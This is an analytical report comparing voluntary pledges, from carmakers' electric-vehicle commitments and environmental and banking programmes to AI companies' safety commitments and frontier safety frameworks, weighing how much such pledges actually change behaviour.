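On 15 December 2025, Ford announced a write-down of $19.5 billion because it no longer expected to earn back that much of its investment in electric vehicles. It cancelled several large electric models. Its electric pickup truck, the F-150 Lightning, would return with an onboard petrol generator to recharge the battery. IndustryWeek's *Ford Scales Back EV Ambitions, Forecasts $19.5 Billion Write-Down* gives the company's reasons as weak demand, high costs and changes in regulation. Jim Farley, the chief executive,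 called the change "a customer-driven shift". Ford still planned smaller, cheaper electric vehicles, including a midsize pickup in 2027, according to Fortune (2025).

Ford kept the percentage in its 2030 sales target but broadened which cars count towards it. In early 2024, the Accelerating to Zero Coalition listed Ford's aim as 50% electric sales worldwide by 2030. In December 2025, Ford again said 50% by 2030, but the figure now included ordinary hybrids, which never plug in, and electric cars that carry a petrol generator. Daily Sabah's *Ford to take $19.5B hit as it overhauls loss-making EV segment* reported that Ford was already at 17% by that measure, while its share of battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids was 7%.

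GM booked $7.6 billion in charges in the second half of 2025. These covered the end of its BrightDrop electric van, factories and equipment that had lost value, and settlements with suppliers whose contracts it cancelled. Fortune (2026) reported that GM would pay about $4.6 billion of this in cash. In its January 2026 filing to the American financial regulator, GM said that the cuts did not affect the electric Chevrolets, GMCs and Cadillacs then on sale, and that it expected further but much smaller charges. By July the total had reached $10.9 billion, according to Automotive Business' *GM dá mais um passo atrás na eletrificação após perdas* (2026).

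That month GM also said it would launch a new generation of petrol Cadillacs in spring 2027 (dpa-AFX's *GM To Launch New Gas-Powered Cadillac Models As EV Strategy Shifts* (2026)), ending the brand's plan to go fully electric. It had already shifted a Michigan plant back towards making petrol trucks, reintroduced plug-in hybrids in North America and postponed its next electric trucks indefinitely.

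GM's executives kept to the long-term aim. Mary Barra, the chief executive, said electric cars were still "the end game" (Shontell, 2026, in *GM CEO Mary Barra is unfazed by the electric slowdown*). Mark Reuss, the president, told an audience in October 2026 that the company was "not walking away" from a world market in which one vehicle in four is electric (Williams, in *General Motors Isn't 'Walking Away' From EVs*). But GM removed electric-vehicle development from its executives' long-term bonuses in 2024, which is probably a better guide to its priorities than interviews.

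The write-downs are also evidence that the earlier plans were serious, because a company that signs only for publicity doesn't build factories and enter battery contracts that later cost it billions to abandon. However, GM's plans predate the declaration, and much of this spending could have resulted from those plans or from the American subsidies available at the time.

### Still on the list

None of the six has formally withdrawn from the declaration. The coalition points out that GM, Ford and Jaguar "stopped short of withdrawing" their final commitments for 2035 or 2040. The companies also don't appear to have mentioned the declaration when they changed course. Volvo's statement covers its electric plans, its climate targets and government policy at length, but not the declaration. Mercedes-Benz, Ford and GM discussed customers, costs and American policy in their public explanations.

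They had little need to mention it, because no carmaker has clearly broken clause D. Even its one present-day requirement, a business strategy that fits the 2035 goal, is hard to test. A petrol Cadillac launched in 2027 could stay on sale for about seven years, a normal model life, and still be discontinued by 2035. GM could say its strategy is on course, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

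The declaration may have influenced GM's and Ford's stated targets. In early 2024, the coalition listed both companies as aiming for 100% electric sales worldwide by 2035. By May 2026, it listed them as aiming for 100% in leading markets by 2035 and worldwide by 2040, which are the declaration's own dates. Either the companies fell back on the weakest promise they had signed, or the coalition filled a gap in its list with the declaration's dates. If the companies did fall back, the declaration may have kept them from weakening their targets further, but it would also have made the weaker targets look respectable.

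The coalition has not treated these changes as breaches. Its review lists each company's changes in a table under a heading about flexibility. It also calls plug-in hybrids a "prolonged transitional bridge", although they don't meet the declaration's standard. After Volvo dropped its target date for going all-electric, a Volvo executive appeared at a coalition event during New York's Climate Week where signatories presented their progress.

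Pressure came from American campaign groups instead. Evergreen Action (2024) published a letter in September pressing carmakers to commit to the 2035 goal in states that had adopted California's rules, whatever happened in the courts or the elections. NRDC's *Automakers Try to Dodge Their EV Commitments* accused the industry of advertising electric pledges while opposing federal emission limits that would have made carmakers keep them. Both groups used the companies' promises to argue for regulation. This is a form of accountability, but it draws on everything a company has promised about electric cars, and carmakers that never signed the declaration had made such promises too.

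### BYD, and the abstainers that went electric anyway

BYD's success would make any pledge it signed look good, but the declaration asked it to continue what it already did best. It sold 4.6 million vehicles in 2025, enough to overtake Ford. It had stopped making petrol-only cars in March 2022, four months after signing. A carmaker cannot redesign its whole range that quickly, so BYD must have been preparing the change well before it signed.

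By the declaration's standard, BYD has also made less progress than its 100% electric label suggests. The coalition put the battery-electric share of its sales at over half in 2022, and sales figures from Ang (2026) imply that it was about 42% in 2024. In 2025 it was 49.6%, and the rest were plug-in hybrids, according to Inovev's *The BYD group sold 4.6 million vehicles in 2025*. To keep its promise for 2035, BYD will have to stop selling plug-in hybrids, now about half its sales, in whichever markets count as leading.

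BMW and Mercedes-Benz are the closest to a matched pair among the twelve. Both are German makers of expensive cars and compete in the same countries under the same rules. Mercedes-Benz signed and BMW did not, yet in 2024 BMW scored 19 for ZEV sales and was rising, while Mercedes-Benz scored 14 and was falling. BMW clearly did not refuse to sign out of reluctance to sell electric cars. One pair cannot prove that signing makes no difference, because BMW may simply have had better models, but a large effect would be hard to reconcile with these scores.

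Hyundai-Kia also made progress without signing. In the ICCT's 2026 rating it was the only carmaker to move up a category, from "laggard" to "transitioner", after it broadened its range of electric models. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai and Kia Move Out of 'Laggard' Status in EV Transition* reports its overall score as 35 out of 100, which only just clears the threshold. Stellantis launched three new electric models in 2025 and became the first company from outside China to enter the top five for the variety of its electric range. It then partly offset this progress by cutting its 2030 target and removing electric-car measures from its executives' short-term bonuses.

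Toyota best fits the critics' picture of an abstainer. Its ZEV sales score of 2 was the lowest of the twelve, and Shen and colleagues note its record of lobbying against ZEV policies. Ford, by contrast, stood out for vocally supporting key regulations. Staying out has not visibly hurt Toyota's business. It sold 11.21 million vehicles in 2025, 4.8% more than the year before, according to Fung's *Global auto sales 2025*. Some of those buyers may have come from signatories that were moving away from petrol, which would be displacement, but total sales cannot show where buyers came from.

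### Why the companies changed course

American policy explains the timing of the largest retreats. The federal tax credit for buyers ended in September 2025, and Ford and GM announced most of their losses within about four months. Farley had predicted that ending the credit would halve the American electric market, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recalled in *Ford CEO Jim Farley said Trump would halve the EV market*. In a filing quoted by Ballentine, GM blamed slower demand in North America on the loss of tax incentives and on weaker emission rules. Companies have an interest in blaming the government for their bad investments, but the timing of these losses supports their explanation.

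GM signed the declaration, but its behaviour followed the conditions in each market. It was expanding its electric sales in China, which never joined the declaration, while it wrote off electric factories in the United States. In 2025 it sold over 1.1 million battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, nearly 1 million of them in China.

Carmakers had warned that their American plans depended on policy. In August 2021, three months before Glasgow, the White House (2021) published a statement in which they collectively accepted a goal for electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, to make up 40–50% of sales by 2030, "with the right complementary policies in place". They lost most of their reason to keep to the goal when those policies ended.

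Mercedes-Benz and Volvo loosened their goals in 2024, before the American reversal, so the end of the tax credit cannot explain their decisions. Both cited the cost of building electric cars and a slower market than they had planned for. Subsidies still mattered outside America. Volvo also cited lost incentives, and in China, electric car sales fell by 10% from the month before when several cities paused a trade-in subsidy in July 2025, according to the IEA.

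Chinese competition probably gave Western carmakers a reason to invest in electric cars but also made those cars harder to sell at a profit. The ICCT describes a widening gap between Chinese companies that are speeding up and older carmakers that are cutting targets and investment. There are signatories on both sides of that gap, with BYD on one and Ford and GM on the other. In 2025, Ford and GM pulled back investment, as did Stellantis and Honda, which had not signed. GM, Stellantis and Honda also cut their 2030 targets.

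Signatories did not clearly keep their targets longer than similar carmakers that did not sign. GM, which signed, and Stellantis, which did not, are roughly comparable because both sell many trucks in the United States. Both cut their 2030 targets in the same year. GM still has a long-term date for selling only ZEVs, and the declaration might be part of the reason, though GM had announced such a date before signing. Ford's promise in Glasgow went furthest beyond its earlier plans, but the pledge seems to have changed very little there. Ford has the lowest electric share of the six signatories and took the largest write-down.

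### How much twelve companies can prove

The statistical evidence is weak. When each of the six signatories is paired with each of the six abstainers, the signatory is ahead on 2024 sales scores in 22 of the 36 pairs, the abstainer is ahead in 13, and one pair is tied. Assigning the labels "signatory" and "abstainer" at random would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. Signatories would have to lead in at least 31 pairs for chance to produce such a split less than one time in twenty. With so few companies, this comparison could reveal only a very large effect and could easily miss a modest one.

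Adding more companies would not remove the selection effect. The rating is also limited because it merges Volvo into Geely and Jaguar Land Rover into Tata, and the ICCT's *Global Automaker Rating 101* says it covers only six markets, with about 81% of world sales. Jaguar Land Rover's electric sales fell by 24% in 2025 for reasons that had little to do with any target, including a cyberattack that disrupted production late in the year.

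The company histories are more conclusive evidence than the averages that signing does not prevent a retreat, because a few counterexamples are enough to show this. Five signatories loosened or delayed their targets, yet they remained signatories and faced no penalty from the coalition that keeps the list. Their histories cannot show whether they would have retreated sooner or further without the declaration.

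## Controlled studies of other voluntary programmes

Twelve carmakers are too few to reveal a modest effect, but researchers studying other voluntary programmes have had hundreds or thousands of companies and factories to compare. These programmes dealt with pollution, human rights and bank lending, not cars or AI. As with the Glasgow Declaration, companies could choose not to join, and most of the programmes did little to members that broke their promises.

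### How one study separated selection from effect

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive. It must then report its progress every year, but the Compact does not verify the reports. Until 2009 the Compact removed a member only after four years without a report. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said the Compact had kept the entry barrier "intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others.

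Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, tested whether members learned. They followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which were members, using ratings of their social and environmental records. The ratings give a company a point for each "strength", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and a point for each "concern", such as substantial emissions or a labour scandal among its suppliers. Concerns are the better test of conduct because they cost more to fix, and earlier research had found that environmental concerns tracked actual pollution while strengths did not.

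The table gives the estimated effect of membership in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies' scores are spread. A positive number under "concerns" means members did worse.

| Method | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Members against non-members in the same year | +2.43 | +1.45 |
| Change after joining against non-members' change | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| The same, with non-members of similar size and profit | +0.96 | +0.49 |
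| The same, matched within the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Instrumental variables | +5.08 | +3.53 |

The first row combines the effect of joining with differences that existed beforehand. Companies that later joined already had more strengths and more concerns than those that didn't, perhaps because companies under criticism had the most to gain from the UN's reputation.

The second row adjusts for differences that existed before joining. Suppose a member goes from three concerns to five while non-members go from one to two. The member ends with three more concerns than the others, but it started with two more, so membership can account for only one. This method, called difference-in-differences, halved the gap in concerns. It assumes that members would have followed the same trend as non-members if they had not joined. That assumption would be wrong for a company that joined because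 it expected a scandal.

Matching makes that assumption more believable. Berliner and Prakash paired each member with five non-members of similar size and profit, then repeated the matching within each sector. The gap shrank further but did not disappear. Matching can only account for traits that researchers can measure, and the data do not include chief executives' reasons for signing.

The last method relies on an instrument, something that pushes companies to join but does not otherwise affect their conduct. Researchers then use only the part of membership that the instrument explains. Berliner and Prakash chose the number of companies in the same sector that had joined a year earlier, at home and abroad, since companies tend to copy their peers. They saw no other way that peers' membership could affect a company's record. But a scandal about clothing factories could push many clothing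 companies to join and also add to each one's concerns. The instrumental estimate is also about five times the difference-in-differences one, another reason to give it less weight.

None of the methods found that members' concerns fell. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and avoided costly ones. Their evidence that membership failed to improve costly conduct is stronger than their evidence that it made conduct worse. For the latter, 42 companies is a small number, and some may have joined when problems were already developing. Analysts might also have scrutinised members more closely, although a separate test found no sign that this affected concerns.

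Studies that don't account for selection can produce more favourable results. Berliner and Prakash cite one by Bernhagen and Mitchell, who compared the world's 2,000 largest companies and found that Compact members were more likely to have human rights policies. Such a policy counts as a strength in the ratings, and some members may have had one before they joined.

### Responsible Care, with and without outside checks

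The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association made all members adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers choose the thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

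King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, had unusually good data because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they also polluted more for their size and type of business.

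Before 1990, companies in the trade association cut their emissions at about the same rate as the others. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox also measured each company's progress relative to its industry. Members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

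Two things could make Responsible Care look less effective than it was. Members may have reported their releases more completely, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The programme may also have led companies that never joined to improve, because its codes called for members to audit and train their suppliers and customers, and because critics may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. If Responsible Care caused part of that fall among non-members, comparing the two groups would hide that benefit. King and Lenox raise this possibility but cannot separate it from other reasons the industry improved.

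They concluded that such programmes probably need penalties from "informed outsiders". From 2005 Responsible Care required outside certification, which gave researchers a rare chance to study the effect of adding checks to a programme. Berliner and Prakash cite a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members began to pollute less than non-members after the change. But the published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, used instrumental variables to address selection bias, and found no discernible average effect on emissions.

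Accidents did not clearly fall either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so even a large sample could miss a modest improvement. Emissions occur every year, so this problem is less likely to explain the first result, on emissions.

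The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% and the greenhouse gas intensity of their production by 14% since 2017. The industry's figures cover only members, so they don't show whether other chemical companies made similar cuts.

### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

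The Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry that ran from 1995 to 2000. The industry hoped it would make regulation of greenhouse gases unnecessary. Each company chose its own commitment and reported on it every year. The department reviewed the reports but did not penalise companies that fell short, and any company could leave at any time.

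Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large power companies. Of these, 62 joined the voluntary programme at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never did. Companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't, so Delmas and Montes-Sancho first predicted how likely each company was to join early, late or not at all, from traits such as its size and the political pressure in its state. They then tested whether those predictions explained each company's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

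Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. Early joiners did significantly better, but late joiners did not. The early joiners faced more pressure from state politicians, had closer ties to the trade association and had already spent more on pollution controls. Late joiners had spent less on those controls than even the companies that stayed out. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was announcing that participants had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged at the 1992 Earth Summit, so a company that joined late could share the credit without contributing. Companies that stayed out risked bad publicity. A non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

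The size of the effect on early joiners is doubtful. Delmas and Montes-Sancho give it as a relative decrease of 14.1%, against 1.6% for all participants. But in their worked example, an average company that joins early goes from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a fall of 70%. Dividing that by five years gives roughly the 14.1%. Few power companies could change their plants so much in so little time. The emissions data also begin in 1996, after the early joiners had signed, so Delmas and Montes-Sancho could not compare these companies' emissions before and after joining. The estimate may partly reflect the kind of company that joins early.

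This weakens any argument that the first signatories of the Glasgow Declaration are the sincere ones. All six large carmakers that signed did so at the launch, and five of them later loosened or delayed a target.

### ISO 14001 and the case for audits

The best result for a voluntary programme comes from ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. A facility must pass an outside audit to be certified, but the penalties for falling short are weak. Potoski and Prakash's 2005 paper *Covenants with weak swords* covered more than 3,000 facilities that American law classes as major sources of air pollution. It found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for each facility's past emissions and legal record and for the likelihood that cleaner facilities choose to certify. Their companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities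 found that certification also improved compliance with the Clean Air Act.

The main weakness is that facilities chose whether to certify, so the result depends on how well the statistical methods make certified and uncertified facilities comparable. A manager who has decided to clean up a plant may seek the certificate as part of the same plan, and that decision would not show up in the plant's past emissions.

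Other studies of ISO 14001 have produced conflicting results. Berliner and Prakash list one that found lower emissions after certification and another that found no effect on environmental performance. Certification was associated with better legal compliance in Mexico, according to the factories' own reports, but not in Britain. Potoski and Prakash (2014) found in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own regulations are, which offers a partial explanation. If so, a good result in the United States may be due as much to the Clean Air Act as to ISO 14001.

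### What the more successful programmes had in common

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who led the first Responsible Care study, later summarised what effective programmes have in common. These programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, have clear and impartial ways to judge compliance, often through third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules. King also cites a government report that credits this research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later studies of certification give little support to that claim, at least for emissions and accidents.

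The evidence for audits is mixed. They accompanied lower emissions under ISO 14001 but made no measurable difference when Responsible Care added them. This may have been because an auditor who checks procedures can approve a factory whose pollution is not falling, or because Responsible Care's members had already made the easy cuts by 2005. The White House accord of September 2026 relies heavily on auditors hired by the companies, so its effect may depend on whether they test the models or only check the paperwork.

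The case for penalties is stronger in theory than in controlled studies, because few voluntary programmes have used them. King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry's safety association, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful in a case study. The association twice passed its findings about a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the industry had few companies and little competition, and all of them operated under a regulator that could close a plant, so the association's promises were voluntary only in a limited sense.

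The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme provides some support for setting specific targets. It aimed to cut releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33% and then 50%. Berliner and Prakash cite research by Khanna and Damon, who found that participants cut their releases more than other companies did. A numerical target makes failure easy to see. It also suits pollution that factories must already report by law, but most AI risks are not covered by such reporting requirements.

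### The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks provide a less encouraging test of specific targets. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021, the same year as the Glasgow Declaration, under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. Its members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets, according to MIT Sloan. At its peak it had nearly 150 members.

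*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used European credit registers to test whether banks' net-zero commitments changed their lending. The registers record individual loans, so they are better evidence than banks' own reports. Banks with commitments did not reduce credit to the sectors they had targeted or lend more to renewable energy projects.

A bank might instead keep lending to a polluting company and press it to change, a possibility Sastry and colleagues also tested. Companies that borrowed from net-zero banks were no more likely to set climate targets or to reduce their verified emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

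In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues used data from 19 European countries and found that committed banks cut lending to their targeted sectors, but no more than other banks did. Someone who only compared their lending before and after they committed could wrongly attribute the cuts to the commitment. The largest banks, and those that already lent most to polluting industries, were the most likely to commit. Committing raised a bank's environmental and social rating. Banks therefore gained the reputational reward that club theory predicts, although committing had no measurable effect on what they financed. The study's main limits are that it covers only European lending and that it appeared three years after the alliance began, too soon to observe slower changes.

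Research on poorer countries is more favourable. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices, and a linked survey of 4,719 companies found that these banks' borrowers were more likely to make green investments. Signing may matter more where climate rules are weak and banks have less expertise. But the banks described their own practices, and those that signed may have been greener already. Sastry and colleagues' loan records and verified emissions are firmer evidence, but they cover only Europe.

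The alliance's largest American members began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The six biggest US banks had all left by early January 2025. Some American politicians alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm competition (Insurance Journal, 2025). Membership, which had once improved a bank's reputation, had become a political liability in the United States.

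The exits spread from the United States to Canada and beyond. A sister group for asset managers had suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025 (ESG Dive, 2025). In August the banking alliance asked its remaining members to vote on whether it should stop having members and become a source of guidance, which UNEP FI (2025) presented as the best way to keep supporting banks. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025. Its guidance on setting climate targets is still available.

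This fits the game theory in one respect, since the group did not hold together after major members left. But in the theory, members leave because others have stopped restraining themselves, and Sastry and colleagues had found that members hardly restrained their lending. Fear of being the next political target is a more likely reason for the later departures. Because there was so little restraint, the end of the alliance may also have changed lending very little, although this cannot be tested with the study's data.

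Three weeks after the closure, the TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reported that banks had made little progress on climate change or had weakened their action. None of the banks it assessed had promised to stop all financing of new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and 61% had no policy to encourage their most polluting clients to change. The Glasgow Declaration has not had a similar run of departures. It had fewer large members to lose, and Ford and General Motors could write off billions of dollars of electric-car investment without having to leave it.

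## Whether AI companies kept their commitments

Researchers can use loan registers to compare what net-zero banks promised with what they did, but nothing similar exists for AI safety. Outsiders cannot see most of a developer's tests, security measures or release decisions, so studies of AI pledges mostly score what companies publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

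In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the White House commitments of 2023. They used the text's wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company brings in outside experts to test its models. A company earned a point for each indicator if material it had published by 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence, not counting leaks or news reports.

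Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. A promise to "protect children", for instance, could be interpreted in many ways.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). The next nine companies scored between 37% and 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

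| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 14 companies got full marks, many because they make no such models |
| Report what models can and cannot do | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities |
| Research social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share it with government |
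| Test models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger named in the text |
| Use AI on large public problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The first row raises the overall average. Without the labelling commitment, the average company scores 47%.

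The paper gives two figures for model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the tables. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the abstract counts it among eleven companies with zero, while the tables give it full marks. By either figure, this commitment had the least public evidence behind it.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may have kept it without disclosing that it did. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has some reason not to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

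A point can also overstate what a company did. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Companies were even more generous in marking themselves. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers had already counted that material under public reporting. Salesforce took credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, without specifying that it covers the company's AI systems.

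The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. Companies that report their models' capabilities are also advertising them, so full marks for that reporting are weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

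The most likely real effect of the commitments is that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models directly. The institute did not exist when the two companies made their commitments, so they cannot simply have been continuing an existing practice. But the institute's own requests may have mattered more than the commitments.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

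These scores describe 2024, and later ratings use other criteria. The Seoul commitments are easier to track over time because each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not.

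The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates seven Seoul signatories, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Five of the seven had published a framework, but Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the French developer Mistral still had not, almost 16 months after the deadline. The index does not rate the other six companies that were overdue in December, so the number overdue may have fallen below eight since then.

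Sixty per cent is a respectable result for a pledge with no penalty, and the Glasgow Declaration contains no commitment as easy to check. But writing a framework costs much less than building a car factory, and some companies needed no pledge to do it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The pledge is more likely to have prompted smaller developers such as Cohere, whose framework received the lowest score in a comparison of all twelve. Since January 2026, a California law has also required large developers to publish and follow a framework, so newer versions are weak evidence of the Seoul pledge's effect.

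Missing the deadline has not visibly hurt Mistral. It went on to sign the European Code of Practice and the Paris Call.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, compared the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each one against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for the decisions.

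Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Most companies could do far better by copying others, since a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and best practice was widest on who is responsible, at 20% versus 75%. Most frameworks described no executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve did not cover internal audits.

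These percentages do not measure broken promises, because the Seoul commitments did not require AI companies to manage risk as a nuclear plant does. The researchers also note that AI risk management is a young field. The scores cover only what the documents contain, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

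One low score comes close to showing an unkept promise. The Seoul signatories had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, yet all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Outsiders would often be unable to tell whether a company had crossed its own threshold, because the threshold was unclear.

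### Developers that never signed

If the Seoul commitments changed behaviour, signatories should publish more frameworks and test results than similar developers that stayed out. The Future of Life Institute rates nine developers, of which only DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4. The third column of the table shows what each company reported about testing whether its flagship model could help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks.

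| Company | Signed in Seoul | Biological, chemical and cyber tests | Framework by June 2026 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Detailed | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Detailed | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Detailed | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Detailed | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | One public cyber test | No | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | No | None reported | No | D- (0.87) |
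| xAI | Yes | Some | Yes | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | None reported | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | None reported | No | F (0.33) |

Five of the seven signatories had published a framework, while neither of the two companies that did not sign had. But two companies picked at random from these nine would both lack a framework one time in six, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The grades are no clearer. Signatories average 1.45 and abstainers 0.67, but the four large American developers with the highest grades account for the whole difference. The other three signatories, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, average 0.62, slightly below the abstainers. Signing also raises a company's grade directly, because the reviewers count it as evidence of good practice, so the grades are a poor test of whether signing improves anything else.

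Nationality also complicates the comparison between companies that signed and those that didn't. Both companies that didn't sign are Chinese. Z.ai, which is also Chinese, signed but still resembles Alibaba more than it resembles Google. In China, at least, signing made no visible difference to whether a company published a framework. Chinese law already requires companies to assess public AI services before release, although these checks focus more on content than on catastrophic risks. The reviewers thought the grades of all three Chinese companies largely reflected that legal environment.

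Some abstainers may test their models more than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not release the results. The domestic commitments it signed in December 2024 include a promise to assess models before release, but they seem to have produced little public evidence so far. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk test results.

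At least one developer that is not on the Seoul list of signatories has also written a framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, published one with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, and sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release. The framework is partly a template for other developers, so it may bind the laboratory less than a company's framework would bind the company.

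Meta refused to sign the European Code of Practice, yet it rose from sixth to fourth place in the ratings and published a long safety report on its Muse Spark model, while Mistral, which signed, came last. Meta had signed in Seoul, so it did not reject every pledge, but its record shows that a single refusal reveals little about a company's testing.

The ratings have critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the document it promised in Seoul.

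### Promises to pause

Publishing a document is easy, so a better test is what a company does when a promise becomes hard to keep. The hardest promise to keep from Seoul was to hold back any model whose risks the developer could not keep below its threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause.

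Anthropic's change was the most explicit. Its framework had committed it to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. In February 2026 the company removed that commitment, arguing that one company's pause does little good if its competitors continue. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

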